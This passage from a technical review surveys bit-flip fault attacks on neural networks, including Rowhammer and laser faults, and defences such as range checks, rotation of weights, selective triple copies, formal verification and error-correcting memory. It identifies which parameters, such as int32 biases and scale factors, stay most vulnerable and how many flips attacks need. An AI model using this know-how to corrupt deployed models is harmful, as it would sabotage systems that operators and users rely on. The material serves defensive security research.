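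Yao and colleagues found that their damaged networks, although no more accurate than random guessing, put almost every input into one class, much as a network does after a large fault in an output bias. The class depended on the images in the attacker's sample. When the search used only images of one class, 18 bit flips made ResNet-20 assign 99.63% of all test images to that class.

### Laser faults guided by simulation

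A laser imposes different limits. In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) tested stored weights on a 32-bit microcontroller. As in the 2021 experiments, the laser could only turn a 0 into a 1. The chip reads four int8 weights at a time, and from any one position the laser could affect only one particular bit of one of the four, so three quarters of the weights were out of reach during any run.

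Researchers first fired the laser at every weight it could reach. On a digit classifier with 620 parameters and 92% accuracy, firing at the most harmful position set 25 bits to 1 and lowered accuracy by 65.5%. They then adapted the Bit-Flip Attack to the laser. For each position, a simulation ranked the bits by gradient, excluded those that were already 1 or out of reach, and chose up to 20. The most harmful position was the most significant bit of the second weight in each group of four.

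The physical test then targeted only those 20 weights. Accuracy fell to 39% after five faults and 25% after ten, then fell no further. The simulated curve was almost the same, though the real faults did slightly more harm, possibly because the laser spot touched neighbouring cells. The close match means designers can simulate this kind of attack realistically, provided they use the right fault model. However, the network was tiny, and Dumont and colleagues expect the main difficulty on other chips to be working out how the memory is arranged.

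### Exact bits or any bit

An attack that needs particular bits becomes much harder as weak cells become rarer. Suppose the attacker's memory can flip one particular bit with probability $q$. The chance of being able to flip all of $r$ particular bits is at best about $q^r$, while the chance of being able to flip at least one of $n$ acceptable bits is

$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

Abumandour and colleagues calculate the chance that an attacker can flip the bits an attack needs, assuming one gigabyte of memory in which one bit in 100 million can flip. If the attack needs one specific bit, the chance is 0.26%. If any one of 1,000 bits would work, the chance is 93% under the formula and between 94.8% and nearly 100% under their fuller model for the tensors in six networks. If the attack needs 28 specific bits, the chance is about $2 \times 10^{-113}$.

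That last figure applies to an attacker who fixes the list before looking at the memory, as the Bit-Flip Attack does. It doesn't apply to DeepHammer, which searches only among bits that can flip. Abumandour and colleagues compared the attacks more fairly by simulating all of them on the same 400 random memory patterns, with up to 32 flips each. With one weak bit in 100 million, CoarseHammer reduced networks to random-guess accuracy in up to 84% of runs, depending on the network, while the Bit-Flip Attack, DeepHammer and B3FA never did.

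DeepHammer flipped more bits than CoarseHammer when weak cells were rarest. Its flips did less damage because each one changed an int8 weight, and the most damaging weights to change were usually not stored in weak cells. CoarseHammer's any-bit attack could use almost any weak cell, because many different bits in a sensitive tensor do damage when flipped.

CoarseHammer's advantage depends partly on what counts as success. When Abumandour and colleagues required only a 10% relative loss of accuracy, DeepHammer did better in four of the 24 combinations of network and memory, and B3FA in one. Real memory can also be much weaker than the most resistant memory they simulated. Their test server had 37 weak bits per million, about 3,700 times as many. On that server, CoarseHammer reduced the median accuracy of ten models to at most 2.2 percentage points above random guessing.

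### What the number of flips measures

Studies of these attacks usually report how many bit flips it takes to reduce a network to random-guess accuracy. Hector and colleagues argue that this goal is too extreme, because a classifier is useless long before that point. They add that most studies set no limit on the number of faults. They trained five copies each of ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on small photographs in ten classes and ran the Bit-Flip Attack five times on every copy. The table gives the range of average flip counts across the five copies of each network.

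| Accuracy reached | ResNet-20 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6–3.6 | 3–4 |
| 50% | 2.4–6.6 | 6.6–9 |
| 25% | 3.6–12.4 | 13.2–19.6 |
| 11% | 7–27.4 | 42.6–113.2 |

The copies of VGG-11 hardly differ until accuracy falls below 50%. Most of the flips, and most of the variation between copies, come from lowering accuracy from 25% to 11%, when the network is already useless. One study may report 43 flips and another 113 only because they trained the same design from different random starting values. The laser study avoided this problem by allowing 20 faults and reporting the accuracy after each one.

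Ten bit flips were enough to break one published VGG-11 because each layer had one weight with a magnitude near 3 while the rest were close to zero. The largest weight in a layer sets the scale factor, so flipping the top bit of any weight in that layer changed it by about 3. Training settings can also affect the number of flips needed. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, shifted that number by about 45 in a fully connected digit classifier but made no difference for ResNet-20.

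Flip counts can also make a network look safer than it is, because the Bit-Flip Attack picks the best next flip without checking which flips would work well together. Suppose an output depends on the product of two weights, both 0.1. Raising either one by 1 adds 0.1 to the product, but raising both adds 1.2. The gradient with respect to each weight has the other weight as a factor, so it stays small until the other weight changes.

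Hector and colleagues found this effect in a digit classifier with one convolutional layer followed by four fully connected ones. The standard attack put almost all its flips in the last layer, where the gradients were largest at the start. After ten flips there, the gradients in the first layer had grown considerably. When the researchers allowed flips only in the first layer, the attack cut accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips. In a version without the convolutional layer, however, the same restriction meant that the attack needed about 40 more flips to cut accuracy to 50%. An attack may therefore be possible with fewer flips than the published count.

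## How protection changes which parameters are vulnerable

Protecting some of a network's parameters changes which ones are worth attacking. A fault changes a prediction only if the wrong value stays in memory until the network reads it, the value differs enough from the correct one, and the difference reaches the output scores. Most defences prevent only one of these conditions, and each leaves some kind of parameter about as vulnerable as before.

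### Limiting how large an error can get

ReLU6 is a version of ReLU that caps its output at 6. When Hong and colleagues used it in AlexNet in 2019, the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47% to 3%. Flipping an exponent bit in a positive weight can still push a neuron's sum to $10^{37}$, but the neuron then outputs only 6, and a network with many neurons can usually tolerate one stuck at its maximum.

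In a network with one hidden layer, this cap means that a fault in a first-layer weight or hidden bias can shift a margin by at most

$$6\,\big|w^{(2)}_{jr} - w^{(2)}_{jc}\big| .$$

Even a capped activation can be too large for a small network. In the earlier worked example, a fault that drives neuron 2 to 6 on the input (1, 0) gives class A a score of 9 and class B a score of 26, so the network chooses B. The cap doesn't protect second-layer weights or output biases, because they act after the last activation function. Some of AlexNet's remaining 3% are probably weights in its last layer.

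A program can also check the parameters themselves. In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, Abumandour (2024) records the smallest and largest parameters of a trained floating-point network and compares every parameter with these limits during use. If a parameter is outside them, the program sets its top exponent bit to 0. This usually restores the exact original value, since that bit is almost always 0 in a trained network. In one of the networks tested, it was 1 in only 13 of 221,794 parameters.

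The table shows the share of parameters in which a single flip could reduce accuracy by at least 10% in relative terms.

| Network | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN (speech) | 51.95% | 7.94% |
| ResNet-8 | 48.74% | 2.81% |
| AutoEncoder | 64.99% | 0.59% |
| MobileNetV1 | 9.60% | 0.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.00% | 0.11% |
| DenseNet121 | 32.40% | 0.09% |

The check increased running time by 2.46% on average. Using separate limits for each tensor reduced the speech network's share further, to 6.4%, but a fault can also change the limits, because they are stored numbers too.

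Range checks on weights and caps on activations add little protection to an int8 network. A trained int8 layer uses most of the 256 possible values, so a range check has little to reject. Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger, a defence that caps each activation layer at the largest value it produced on a sample of the training data. CoarseHammer, their attack on high-precision tensors, succeeded as often with Ranger as without it on all six image and audio networks. An int8 network already clips each layer's output to the range its integers can represent, and in 91% of the layers Ranger's limits were the two ends of that range. A flip in a high bit of an int32 bias drives a whole channel to one end of the range on every input, which is still within Ranger's limits in those layers.

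Stricter limits helped only one of the six networks. When each channel had its own limit, applied to every operation up to the output scores, CoarseHammer's success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5% on ResNet50 but stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five.

These results are consistent with the one for ReLU6. The AlexNet figure covers single flips across all parameters, and biases are so few that the figure would barely change even if every bias were vulnerable. CoarseHammer flips several bits, all in the sensitive tensors.

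A range check might work better on int32 biases than a cap on activations, because many biases use only a small part of the int32 range. In the quantized driving network, flipping bit 15 or any higher bit pushes any of the six output biases outside the range the six span, while flipping bit 14 moves a score by only about 2. But Abumandour tested the check only on floating-point networks and chose a different defence for quantized ones.

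### Limiting where an error can go

Aegis adds a small classifier, called an exit, to each block of a ResNet and takes the output for each input from a randomly chosen exit. A fault in a late layer can't affect the output of an earlier exit. Aegis also trains the exits on a copy of the network that a gradient-based search has damaged. Together, these measures raised the number of bit flips the Bit-Flip Attack needed by a factor of up to 38.

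Aegis's random exits did much less against faults in biases. Abumandour and colleagues ran CoarseHammer on ResNet18 protected by Aegis, and every run still reached random-guess accuracy, after a median of six flips instead of four. Most of the targeted tensors are in the first convolution and the first group of blocks, which feed at least eight of the nine exits. Random exits therefore protect late layers far better than early ones. Training the exits on CoarseHammer's own flips raised the median to ten, but 99% of runs still succeeded.

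In language models, the worst single faults are in weights whose input is unusually large. *Rotated Robustness* describes a defence that spreads such an input over many channels. If $X$ holds a layer's inputs and $W$ its weights, then for any orthogonal matrix $Q$ (one that rotates or reflects without changing lengths),

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W) .$$

The designer computes $Q^{\top}W$ once, rounds it to int8 and stores it in place of $W$. At inference, the model multiplies each protected layer's input by $Q$. Apart from rounding, the layer's output is unchanged.

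The method builds $Q$ from steps that mix two channels at a time. One step turns the pair $(a, 0)$ into $(a/\sqrt2,\, a/\sqrt2)$. After $d$ steps, $a$ is spread over $2^d$ channels, each holding a value of magnitude $|a|/2^{d/2}$. In OPT-125M, the large input in channel 706 is about 6. Nine steps spread it over 512 channels at about 0.27 each, so a single weight no longer multiplies the whole value. To save computation, the method mixes the most extreme channels the most.

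A rotation removes the rare weights whose flips do exceptional damage. It doesn't reduce the average squared error from random flips of a given size, because it preserves the sum of the squared inputs. The tests with random flips are consistent with this. Liu and Chen repeated their OPT-125M test on four more models, with 1,000 trials each and the same flip probability, and again counted a run as failed if perplexity exceeded 100.

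| Model | Failed runs without rotation | Worst perplexity without rotation | Worst perplexity with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.2% | 226 | 15.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1% | 153 | 12.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1% | 934 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 32,500 | 8.43 |

None of the thousand runs with rotation failed. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, but that is well below the unprotected rate for Qwen2.5-7B.

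The defence also made the models harder to damage with flips chosen by a gradient search. Without protection, 2 to 18 of these flips raised the perplexity of each of the eight models above 100. When Liu and Chen repeated the search on the rotated weights, OPT-125M exceeded that perplexity after 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99, while the other six models stayed below it for all 100 flips.

An attacker who knows the rotation could try to recreate a known fault. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, one particular flip raises perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000. Producing the same disturbance in the rotated model takes 6,133 flips. A different set of faults might do as much harm with fewer flips, so 6,133 is not a guaranteed minimum.

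Much of the benefit seems to come from rotation itself. QuaRot, a rotation that other researchers designed to make quantization more accurate, did about as well as the newer method in the random tests and on five of the eight models in the gradient search. The newer method did better on the three smallest models and usually added less overhead. It increased storage by 0.1 to 0.6%, the time to read a prompt by 5 to 14%, and the time to generate a token by 0.5 to 10%. QuaRot increased the time to read a prompt by 14 to 68%.

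Rotation doesn't protect the normalization weights, because scaling each channel and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first and then scaling. It also doesn't protect the scale factors, the token embedding table, or the stored description of the rotation. Liu and Chen assumed that the attacker couldn't alter any of these. With rotation, the normalization weights and scale factors may be easier targets than the int8 weights that caused the worst failures without it.

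### Keeping extra copies of a few parameters

The most direct protection is to keep three copies of each number and take a majority vote. Tripling a whole network adds 200% to its storage, but the sensitive high-precision tensors of a quantized network are small. Abumandour tripled only those tensors, which increased storage by 3.7% of the model's size on average and 8.2% at worst, and running time by 0.3% on average. The storage overhead depends on the model. The speech recogniser that keeps 9.7% of its parameter bits in int32 tensors would need 19% more parameter storage.

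If each stored bit is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, a bit-by-bit vote gives the wrong result with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 .$$

If one bit in 100,000 is wrong, the vote fails for about three bits in ten billion. Voting on whole 32-bit values is weaker, because errors in different bits of two copies leave no majority. An attacker can't rely on errors being correlated across copies, and must corrupt the same bit in two copies before the program repairs either. The int8 weights have no copies, so an attacker can still target them with a search such as the Bit-Flip Attack.

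Repair between votes matters when faults keep arriving. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza et al., 2024) describes a neural network on a chip for the Large Hadron Collider. It has about 2,000 six-bit weights, and radiation flips one of their bits roughly every 15 seconds. The system reloads the weights every four hours. By then, about 960 flips have left about 7% of the 12,720 bits wrong. If three copies each took faults at this rate and were not repaired between reloads, a vote would still leave about 1.4% of the bits wrong, or nearly 180.

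The chip's designers tripled every weight, and FKeras is a tool for finding out which copies they could do without. It ranks weights using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. From its $k$ largest eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and their eigenvectors $v_i$, the tool gives the weights $\theta$ the scores

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot \theta)\,v_i .$$

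It lists the top bits of all the weights in order of score, then all the second bits, and so on. Calculating the scores takes time proportional to the number of weights, far less than testing every flip.

Weng and colleagues checked the ranking by flipping every bit of the collider network. For the top bits, its rank correlation with the actual damage was 0.51 (1 is a perfect match). This was better than ranking by gradient, but the ranking could still easily miss a sensitive weight. The fixed order of the bits causes further mistakes, because flipping some second bits does more harm than flipping many top bits.

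Still, the bits differ enough in their effect that protecting only some of them can save hardware. Flips in 63.5% of the bits increased the network's error at least slightly, but flips in the three lower bits of each weight had little effect. Storing three copies of only the upper three bits would add 100% to storage, compared with 200% for copying every bit. Weng and colleagues report that leaving some of the weights without copies would reduce resilience only a little.

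### Proving which parameters need no protection

If its fault model is right, a proof will not miss a dangerous bit, as a ranking can. BFAVerifier, the tool by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, saves work by checking all the allowed values of one parameter together. One to four flips in an 8-bit parameter can occur in 162 patterns, and each would otherwise need its own proof for the whole region of inputs. For the 8-bit digit classifiers, the combined method took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 hours for separate proofs.

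Tracking only the range of each value through the network is often too imprecise. Suppose a hidden value $h$ lies between 1 and 2, class A scores $3h$, and class B scores $h + 1.5$. A's score lies between 3 and 6 and B's between 2.5 and 3.5, so the ranges overlap and don't show that A always wins. A does always win, because its lead is $2h - 1.5$, which is at least 0.5. BFAVerifier therefore records each neuron's highest and lowest values and how the neuron depends on earlier ones.

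The tool can overestimate a ReLU's output. If a neuron's sum $z$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the tool uses the straight line $\tfrac34(z+1)$ as the upper limit on ReLU's output. At $z = 0$, this allows an output of 0.75, although the real output is zero. When the overestimate prevents a proof, the tool divides the range of faulty values into smaller parts and tries each separately. Only parameters that are still unresolved go to the slower exact solver.

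Zhang and colleagues obtained a definite answer for all 2,160 checks on digit classifiers with between 8,280 and 52,460 parameters. With about 110,000 parameters, 326 of 360 checks finished within the one-hour limit, and with about 130,000, 306 did. They verified only a sample for networks of up to six million parameters, and current language models are thousands of times larger.

The two networks with 110,000 and 130,000 parameters passed every check that used a fixed image and flipped one or two bits in a single parameter. The earlier 8-bit network, with half as many neurons per layer, had a damaging flip for every image tested. But size alone doesn't determine whether a network is vulnerable, since an even smaller network, with 30 neurons in each of five hidden layers, also passed every single-flip check when it used 8 bits.

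Networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions did much worse. On average, at least 98% of their parameters were provably safe for each safety rule examined, yet the exact solver found a flip that broke the rule in 133 of 165 checks. The solver ruled out such a flip in only three checks and the faster method in 11, while the other 18 ran out of time. A network can therefore be unsafe even when nearly all its parameters are safe, although few parameters then need copies.

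The unsafe parameters were more common in the early layers of the aircraft networks and in the middle layers of the small digit classifiers. A designer who protected the first layer by rule of thumb would have missed many of them in the digit classifiers.

These proofs apply to faults in one parameter at a time. Zhang and colleagues quantized biases to the same 4 or 8 bits and the same scale as weights, so a fault can't change a bias very much. A proof for such a network doesn't apply to one with int32 biases, and it doesn't cover faults in the scale factors. Extending the method to wider biases only requires checking a wider range of faulty values, but many output biases would then fail the check because they really are vulnerable.

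### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory protects all parameters in the same way. In the DDR4 arrangement that Abumandour describes, each group of 64 data bits has eight extra check bits. Codes of this size usually correct one wrong bit in the group and detect two. Three or more wrong bits may go undetected or cause the memory to change a bit that was right.

Error-correcting memory works very well against scattered faults. An int8 ResNet18 has about 11.2 million parameters, stored in 1.4 million groups of eight. If one bit in 100,000 is wrong, the model contains about 900 wrong bits, but there is only about a 30% chance that even one group contains two. The memory therefore corrects nearly all the wrong bits, whether they are in weights, biases or scale factors.

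Attacks can concentrate several faults in one group of bits. Breier and colleagues' electromagnetic pulses changed about 6% of the bits in a block, which would put about four errors in each 72-bit group. Rowhammer can also cause several errors in one group. Abumandour cites successful attacks on error-correcting memory, including systems designed to survive the failure of an entire memory chip. Lin and colleagues' GPUThor also defeated error correction on an NVIDIA workstation graphics card. Error correction makes attacks harder, but it doesn't guarantee that the stored parameters are correct.

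Separating the memory of different programs can prevent one program's Rowhammer faults from reaching another's data. Abumandour and colleagues cite one such system that uses 7.2% more memory and another that uses up to 50% more. Keeping the small high-precision tensors on the processor chip might add less overhead for some devices. Rowhammer can't reach them there, although a laser still could.

Many software defences protect only the parameters that earlier attacks targeted. According to Abumandour and colleagues, one scheme stores error-correcting codes within the int8 weights but leaves the int32 biases unprotected. Another relies on the assumption that biases are too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely. Others check the layers that a gradient search would select, or add decoy weights to attract such a search. Using one-bit weights raised the number of flips the Bit-Flip Attack needed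 on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541, but it didn't change the high-precision tensors.

### Finding and repairing damage

Detection helps only if the response does less harm than the fault. RADAR keeps a short checksum for each group of weights and suppresses a group when its checksum no longer matches. This can limit the damage from a few bit flips chosen by an attacker. But in Liu and Chen's tests with random flips, a group of 512 weights contained 1.2 wrong bits on average, and RADAR suppressed so many groups that the language model failed in every run. The same model without a defence failed in at most 3.4% of runs.

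A more precise repair requires finding the damaged weights first. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) propose two methods for language models in *BitFlipScope*. One needs a clean copy of the model. It runs both models on the same text to find where their internal values begin to differ, then compares checksums for only the tensors in that area and restores the wrong weights exactly. Reloading the whole model would be simpler, but they argue that reading so much data can be slow and that the saved copy may be partly damaged.

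Without a clean copy, the program varies the contribution of each block. If $h_i$ is the input to block $i$ and $F_i$ is what the block adds to it, the program computes

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha\,F_i(h_i)$$

with eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 1.4, and adds up how far each one moves the loss from its value at $\alpha = 1$. A block whose total is far above the median is the likely location of the fault. The program then reduces that block's contribution.

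This second method can't restore the original weights, and weakening a block also removes some of its useful computation. The method may also misidentify an intact block as damaged. Some language models depend on a single large value that an early block produces, so scaling that block could change the loss sharply even when all its weights are correct. Karamat and colleagues compare the blocks only with one another, which makes an unusual but intact block hard to distinguish from a damaged one. The method also can't remove faults in the token table or the final normalization weights, because these lie outside the blocks.
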